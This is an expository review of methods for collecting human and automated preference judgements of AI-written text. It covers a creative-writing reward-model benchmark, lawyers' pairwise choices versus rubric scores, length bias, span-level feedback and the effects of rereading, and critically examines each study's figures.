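When quality is hard to define, researchers can try to remove differences that plainly aren't a matter of taste and study what remains. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and the researchers aimed to exclude pairs that differed greatly in length.

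Eleven annotators experienced in judging creative work, four for English and seven for Chinese, took eight hours of training and scored each text from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The table shows how often different kinds of automated judge picked the same winner as the annotators, where guessing would give 50%. The 64.6% is calculated from the published scores.

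| Judge | Average for both languages | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward models, which output only a score | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning first | 64.6% | 81.8% |
| General chatbots | 53.9% | 68.7% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that current reward models mostly detect errors and hardly recognise creative quality. They emphasise the contrast between 52.7% and 81.8%, but the second figure is one model's result in one language, so 64.6% is a fairer comparison. The 52.7% average is also uncertain, because two quite different reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

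The pairs aren't matched for length either. In English, the winning texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. Some very long winners raise the first average, but the medians also differ, at about 960 and 790. The difference isn't necessarily a sign of bias, but the benchmark can't show what people prefer when length is equal.

Most important, the annotators applied a particular standard of good writing. The guidelines reserve the top mark for original, fluent work of publishable quality, and annotators had to check that "overly ornate or complex sentences" did not spoil the reading experience. A reward model trained on the ratings of people who enjoy ornate prose would lose points here even if it predicted those ratings perfectly, because its raters and the benchmark's annotators had different standards. Despite its title, the benchmark also can't be used to compare the tastes of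 two cultures, because the English and Chinese annotators judged different texts.

### Error or taste

No existing standard can show whether raters who choose striking prose are wrong. Raters can agree because they use the same shortcut, experts have their own tastes, and a marking guide reflects the preferences of whoever wrote it.

The first argument for taste is that style is part of what readers want. Lambert makes this argument in *Style and information*, a textbook chapter published by Manning. He argues that style can't be separated from the information it carries, and that people value it so much that a retelling of familiar material, such as the history book *Sapiens*, can become a bestseller. He thinks the same applies to AI, and writes that if preference training only made models more fun, "that is delivered value." Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, did very well on Chatbot Arena,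 and the accepted explanation was their more entertaining personality.

This argument is stronger for fiction than for factual answers. An answer that gives a wrong date is wrong however vivid the sentence, but a story has no separate content that the imagery might hide. Diederich's distinguished readers fell into five schools that disagreed about what matters in an essay, and it would be odd to call four of those schools mistaken. Defenders of taste can add that most people will read a chatbot's story once, at their own speed, so a first impression may be what a developer should measure.

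Critics of the preference can call it an error by the raters' own standards, without claiming better taste. A reader may enjoy the ventilator's sigh in R1's story about sounds kept in jars, then realise, as Mills did, that the detail makes no sense. If that reader now likes the story less, the first choice was wrong by their own standard. A choice can be wrong in this way even if the rater noticed nothing amiss at the time. A rater's confident explanation of the choice would prove little, since Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had never made.

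Careful reading changes a reader's experience as well as correcting it, so a second judgement isn't automatically more accurate than the first. People who have to explain a joke often stop finding it funny, and readers who know that someone will ask about a metaphor may reject it to seem discerning. These effects are a much better reason to doubt the second judgement when an image loses its charm under analysis than when it turns out to make no sense.

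Both sides are therefore probably right about some of the same votes. A preference for ornate prose is an error if it depends on overlooking nonsense, but if it survives the reader's own close attention, it is a taste, and a developer who overrules it is imposing another taste. The whispering shadow differs from both cases because every vote was sound, and the mistake was treating a vote on one story as a vote on the model.

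It is unknown how much of the error in readers' first judgements is noise and how much is bias towards ornate prose. To help find out, researchers could ask readers to choose between an ornate and a plain story, then to choose again after close reading. If as many people switched to the ornate story as away from it, the first choices were merely noisy. If most of the switches were to the plain story, ornate prose had an initial advantage that it lost on close reading.

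## Tests of other ways to collect judgements

Usually, a rater reads two texts once and picks one. Developers could change this procedure by having raters choose again after close reading, hiring more skilled raters, giving raters a marking scheme, or having them mark individual passages. Few researchers have compared such alternatives with a plain choice, and in the most thorough comparison the plain choice did better.

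### Lawyers' choices and lawyers' scores

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise choices with scores from a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. Fifty-one lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience took part. The 30 tasks were typical of work at a large American law firm, such as preparing questions for a first client interview or finding the contract terms that a takeover would trigger. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

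To compare the two methods fairly, the researchers needed to know which outputs were better without using either method, so they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three standards: excellent, good and intermediate. The standards differed in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. For each task, a lawyer received one output of each standard and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next.

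| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| How often the higher-standard output won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row. The gap between choices and rubrics is 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Choices also did better than rubrics in both litigation and business tasks, and for all eight language models tested as judges. Three outputs need three judgements under either method, so choices save time overall. The researchers valued most of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour. At that rate, a typical choice costs $4 and a typical rubric score nearly $10.

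The pooled correlation is much more impressive than the individual choices because the lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of standards on each task. If 17 people each have a 66.9% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The lawyers' pooled choices put the two standards in the right order 91% of the time.

Pooling the rubric scores gave the right order only 57% of the time. On about three-quarters of individual criteria, the better and worse outputs earned the same number of points. In a sample of 84 criteria, 67 matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness, so most of the criteria were relevant, but they were too coarse to separate outputs that all covered the main points. A finer rubric might do better, and a rubric can at least show where an output fell short, which simply choosing the better output can't.

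The differences between these outputs were fairly subtle, as they are between two competent pieces of prose. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the excellent output over the good one only 69% of the time. The researchers chose not to make the differences more obvious.

But the six qualities all rose and fell together, so a lawyer who cares most about precision and one who cares most about depth should prefer the same output. One of two competent stories may have the better plot and the other the better sentences, so readers can disagree without either being wrong. The researchers also tried outputs with mixed strengths and found a similar advantage for choices, but only with automated judges.

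### Length in the lawyers' choices

The higher-standard output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Anyone who always picked the longer output would have done far better than the lawyers, who evidently weighed other things too. The lawyers chose the higher standard only slightly more often when the difference in length was larger, 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

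To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent outputs stayed the same. The weaker outputs had been shorter, and Claude rewrote them to be longer than the excellent ones by about the same amount. The excellent outputs' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The researchers split the original win rate into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that goes with everything else, Q:

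before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so lawyers would choose the excellent output about 57% of the time if the lengths were equal. Length accounted for about two-thirds of its original advantage. The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the remaining advantage could be very small. The calculation also assumes that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, and that the rewriting changed only the length.

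That last assumption is doubtful. A longer legal memo can cover more exceptions, and the lawyers may have switched because the rewritten output was better. In that case the label "excellent" no longer identified the better text, and the lawyers weren't biased.

If the same proportion applied to all the pairs in the main experiment, the lawyers' 66.9% would shrink to about 56% at equal length, hardly more than the rubrics' 54.2%. However, the researchers didn't run the same test on the rubric scores, and a longer output has more chances to earn points. Choices were clearly faster, and better at recovering the intended order, but it is unknown whether they would still have been better with outputs of equal length.

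### Do ratings and choices agree?

The lawyers never used both methods on the same task, so their results can't show whether one person's ratings and choices match. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 students on a graduate computer science course. The students rated old chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between pairs of the same answers.

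Choices were about as reliable as ratings. Kappa between two students was 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for the preferences implied by their ratings. A student's choice matched the order of that student's own ratings in only 60% of pairs. In another 28%, the student had no preference under at least one method, and in the remaining 12%, the two methods gave opposite winners.

In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the difference between two responses' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the choice between them, compared with 0.55 among the students. The students' figure is probably a better guide to how far two separate judgements agree. NVIDIA's raters scored both responses and then chose between them in one sitting, so they could easily make their choices fit their scores. NVIDIA had also combined several people's answers and removed outliers.

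The same NVIDIA data do show one advantage of having raters choose between two responses: they can register many small differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. When two responses had equal scores, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Much less is known about fiction. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study whether models write worse stories when users reveal their instructions one at a time. Three volunteers rated the stories in 50 pairs on five qualities. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, ranged from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft. On average, they still gave higher marks to stories written from complete instructions, by 0.53 points out of 5 for structure and 0.46 for craft.

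For the pairwise part, Singh and colleagues used 30 different pairs, with one person choosing in each. No pair went through both methods, so the study can't show whether the two methods agree. The researchers instead compared people's choices with those of an automated judge. The two matched on overall writing quality in 40% of pairs, which is little better than guessing among three possible outcomes, including a tie. Automated ratings agreed more closely with the volunteers' ratings, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.63. This doesn't show that ratings are better data than choices, because an average of three people's ratings is steadier than one person's choice.

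### Marking good and bad passages

Another approach still has raters choose between answers, but also collects more detailed feedback. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people compared long answers to difficult questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer.

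When people marked passages, each pair took them 455 seconds, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. They marked about ten passages per pair, so the extra 36 seconds come to only three or four seconds per passage. Marking must have replaced some of the time they would otherwise have spent weighing up the answers. The percentage increase would probably be larger for quick judgements, such as those of the professional annotators who took less than a minute per pair.

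The researchers then had Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had written the answers, correct the disliked passages one at a time. Each correction produced a new training pair, with the corrected answer as the preferred one. Finally, people compared models trained on different kinds of pair, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores.

| Training pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|
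| None | 1,383 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 1,465 |
| Original answer and first correction | 1,525 |
| Original answer and fully corrected answer | 1,612 |
| Every step from original to fully corrected | 1,634 |

The best model's lead of 169 points over plain choices means it should win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The 95% interval for this lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so the method probably helps, but how much is very uncertain. Having more training pairs wasn't the main reason for the lead, since the model scored 1,620 when the researchers cut the number of steps to match the other methods.

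The gain may have come from the rewriting rather than the human marks. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test having the model look for its own weak passages, and they say they don't know whether the method would improve the best current models.

Raters agreed moderately about which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all about which passages to mark. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since they did not have to mark every good or bad passage. They marked nine times as many disliked passages as liked ones. For fiction, the method might therefore remove strained metaphors, if raters dislike them. It would be less useful for fixing a character with no motive or a plot that goes nowhere, because there is no single passage to highlight. The trial did not test stories or measure surface-feature bias.

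### Which fault each remedy addresses

The changes that developers could make address different faults, and most have little or no direct evidence that they reduce surface-feature bias.

| Change | Fault it addresses | Cost | Possible new bias | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters | Lack of skill | Higher pay and fewer available people | The shared taste of one profession | Partly: their choices differ, but they still have surface biases |
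| Detailed rubrics | A vague question | About 2.5 times as long per judgement among lawyers | Neglect of anything the rubric leaves out | Yes, in law, where they did worse than choices |
| Marked passages | A vague question, and perhaps haste | 9% more time in one trial | Too much weight on faults that are easy to point to | For training, but not for bias |
| Written reasons | Haste | Time to write them | Preference for choices that are easy to defend | Effect on choices untested |
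| Longer or repeated reading | Haste | Up to twice the reading time or more | Liking a text because it has become familiar | Only indirectly |
| Several outputs by one model | Too small a sample of text | Fewer labels for the same reading | One memorable text may colour the whole set | Untested |
| Statistical correction | Known surface features, whatever the cause | Almost no rater time | Removal of real quality along with the feature | Yes, but whether it removes only bias is unknown |

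A developer could combine several of these methods. For example, Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use a rubric to guide a pairwise choice instead of adding up points. This might make the question less vague while keeping the advantages of a pairwise choice, but they did not test it.

### Trained raters

Training changes what raters prefer, as the comparisons of writers and general readers showed, but an experiment with exam papers suggests that trained raters can still be influenced by surface features. In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022), researchers at Cambridge University Press & Assessment made two versions of each of 40 physical education papers. The versions differed only in handwriting, neatness, spelling and grammar, or whether some wrong answers had been left blank. Ten experienced examiners ranked the papers in groups of four.

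A blank and a wrong answer both earn zero, yet papers with blanks lost the equivalent of about five marks out of 60. Papers with clearer handwriting gained nearly as much, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Spelling and neatness each made a difference of only about one mark, which could easily be chance. With ten papers for each feature, the estimates are rough, but the result for blanks is good evidence that skilled people can rely on an obvious cue when they judge a whole piece of work. The handwriting result is less clear evidence of this, because examiners have to be able to read an answer to tell whether it is right.

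Hemingway-bench, a ranking by the rater supplier Surge AI, comes closest to this approach for AI writing. Professional screenwriters, poets and other experienced writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons, scored eight qualities and each piece as a whole, and explained their decisions. One human judge rejected a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences as "excessive to the point of parody", while an automated judge from another writing benchmark preferred it.

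Surge AI says Arena's users often vote after a few seconds and reward a strong first impression. It didn't have hurried or untrained people judge the same pairs, so its ranking can't show whether skill or extra time made the difference. The company also sells expert judgement, so it has a financial interest in the result.

Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended ranking less often than those with four to seven years, choosing the higher-standard output 55.7% of the time compared with 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length or preferred a brief memo, but there were only seven of them, so a few unusual people could account for the result.

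Developers can also ask skilled writers to edit texts instead of choosing between them. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses such edits to build reward models for writing. It defines good writing partly as free of clichés and "not unnecessarily ornamental". This definition directly addresses the critics' complaint, but using it means taking a side in the argument about taste in advance.

### Written reasons

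Having to explain a choice might make raters read more closely, but this effect is untested because none of these trials asked a random half of the raters for reasons and compared their choices with everyone else's. It might also make raters switch to the text that is easier to defend, such as a dull story over one with a single obvious mistake.

NVIDIA used its raters' explanations to train a model that compares two responses in writing before picking a winner. The model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. The explanations in *HelpSteer2-Preference* averaged 483 characters. For the next dataset, Wang and colleagues limited raters to one or two sentences, which cut the average to 215.

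The reasons raters give are also an unreliable way to detect bias. Half the examiners in the Cambridge experiment mentioned crossings-out or other untidiness while they worked, although neatness had almost no effect on their rankings. Two said they had tried to ignore handwriting or hadn't focused on it, although it may have made a difference of nearly five marks.

### Longer and repeated reading

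The lawyers chose the higher-standard output 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half. Haste may have caused more mistakes, but the lawyers set their own pace. The higher-standard outputs were also nearly always longer, so the lawyers may just have favoured longer outputs more in the slower evaluations.

In 1993, Dixon, Bortolussi and colleagues had people read Jorge Luis Borges's story "Emma Zunz" twice, in either the original or a version without the narrator's uncertainty. Frequent readers liked the original more after the second reading, but they did not like the simplified version any more than before. Later studies with poems and films had similar results, which suggests that people need a second look to appreciate unusual artistic choices.

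Kuijpers and Hakemulder (2018), in *Understanding and Appreciating Literary Texts Through Rereading*, repeated the Borges experiment with 97 students and found no overall increase in liking for either version on a second reading. They then gave 51 book club members either the opening of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* or a plain rewrite. The original includes lines such as "Clockhands joined palms in respectful greeting when I came", while the rewrite simply says that the narrator was born at midnight. These readers did like the text more the second time, by the same amount for both versions, and the increase was related to how well they felt they understood the text.

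This study comes closer than the AI studies to the missing experiment on imagery, because the rewrite removed most of the figurative language but kept the events. The results show no sign that ornate prose loses its appeal on a second reading. But each person read only one version, and Rushdie's metaphors make sense. An image that works only if the reader doesn't think about it might do worse on a second reading.

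A second reading can also introduce bias. If people like a text more once it feels easier to understand, they may favour whichever text they reread. De Langis and colleagues found that raters most often go back to the response they are about to choose, so optional rereading could strengthen a first impression instead of correcting it. Asking raters to reread both texts would avoid this, but reading two 500-word stories would then take more than eight minutes instead of about four.

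Reading a story in full just once can change a judge's mind. One of Surge AI's writers thought at first that a story made no sense, found in the third paragraph that "the mental fog began to clear", and ended up preferring it. A rater who stopped after the opening would probably have chosen the other story.

### Several outputs by one model

To notice that a model puts a whispering shadow in every story, raters would have to compare several of its stories with several by another model. They can't notice it by spending more time on a single pair. None of these trials tested comparisons of several stories.

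Suppose each set contains three 500-word stories. Reading both sets takes 12.5 minutes, as long as three ordinary comparisons, but gives the developer one label instead of three. The label is also harder to use in training, because a preference for a set doesn't show which story to reward. Judging sets is therefore better suited to ranking models than to training them.

A full ranking would recover some of the lost information. When the Cambridge examiners ranked papers in groups of four, each ranking gave six pairwise results, one for each pair. But those papers came from different pupils, so the examiners had no chance to notice one writer's habits. Raters who compare sets of AI stories may be too alert to repetition if they know they are looking for it, and penalise a recurring word that no ordinary reader would mind.

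### Statistical correction

Developers can apply a correction such as style control to votes they already have, without extra rating time. *compar:IA* warns that stylistic bias is hard to prevent during voting. It also mentions evidence that the opening of a response has a disproportionate influence, which a correction based on total word and heading counts would not remove.

Such corrections can miss a lot, as the ratings in PRISM show. Chen and colleagues used the weights they had estimated from the first answers in each conversation to predict which of two later answers by the same model a person would prefer. The predictions were right only 54.8% of the time, so the features they measured did not capture most of what decided these choices. Length also mattered more when the prompt was longer, so a single correction for length would tend to remove too little of its effect after long prompts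 and too much after short ones.

In the lawyers' comparisons, the response intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a regression that controlled for length would have removed almost all of the intended difference in quality. Reversing the lengths gave the researchers information they could not have got from any regression on the original votes, but it could not separate bias from the value of the extra content.

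A developer could run the same test on a small sample of judgements and use the result to decide how strongly to correct the rest. At $4 each, 300 judgements would cost about $1,200. The estimate for the lawyers was imprecise even with 300 judgements, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 20.5 percentage points for the part associated with length. Only 12 people made those judgements, so recruiting more raters would narrow the interval more than asking each rater for more judgements.
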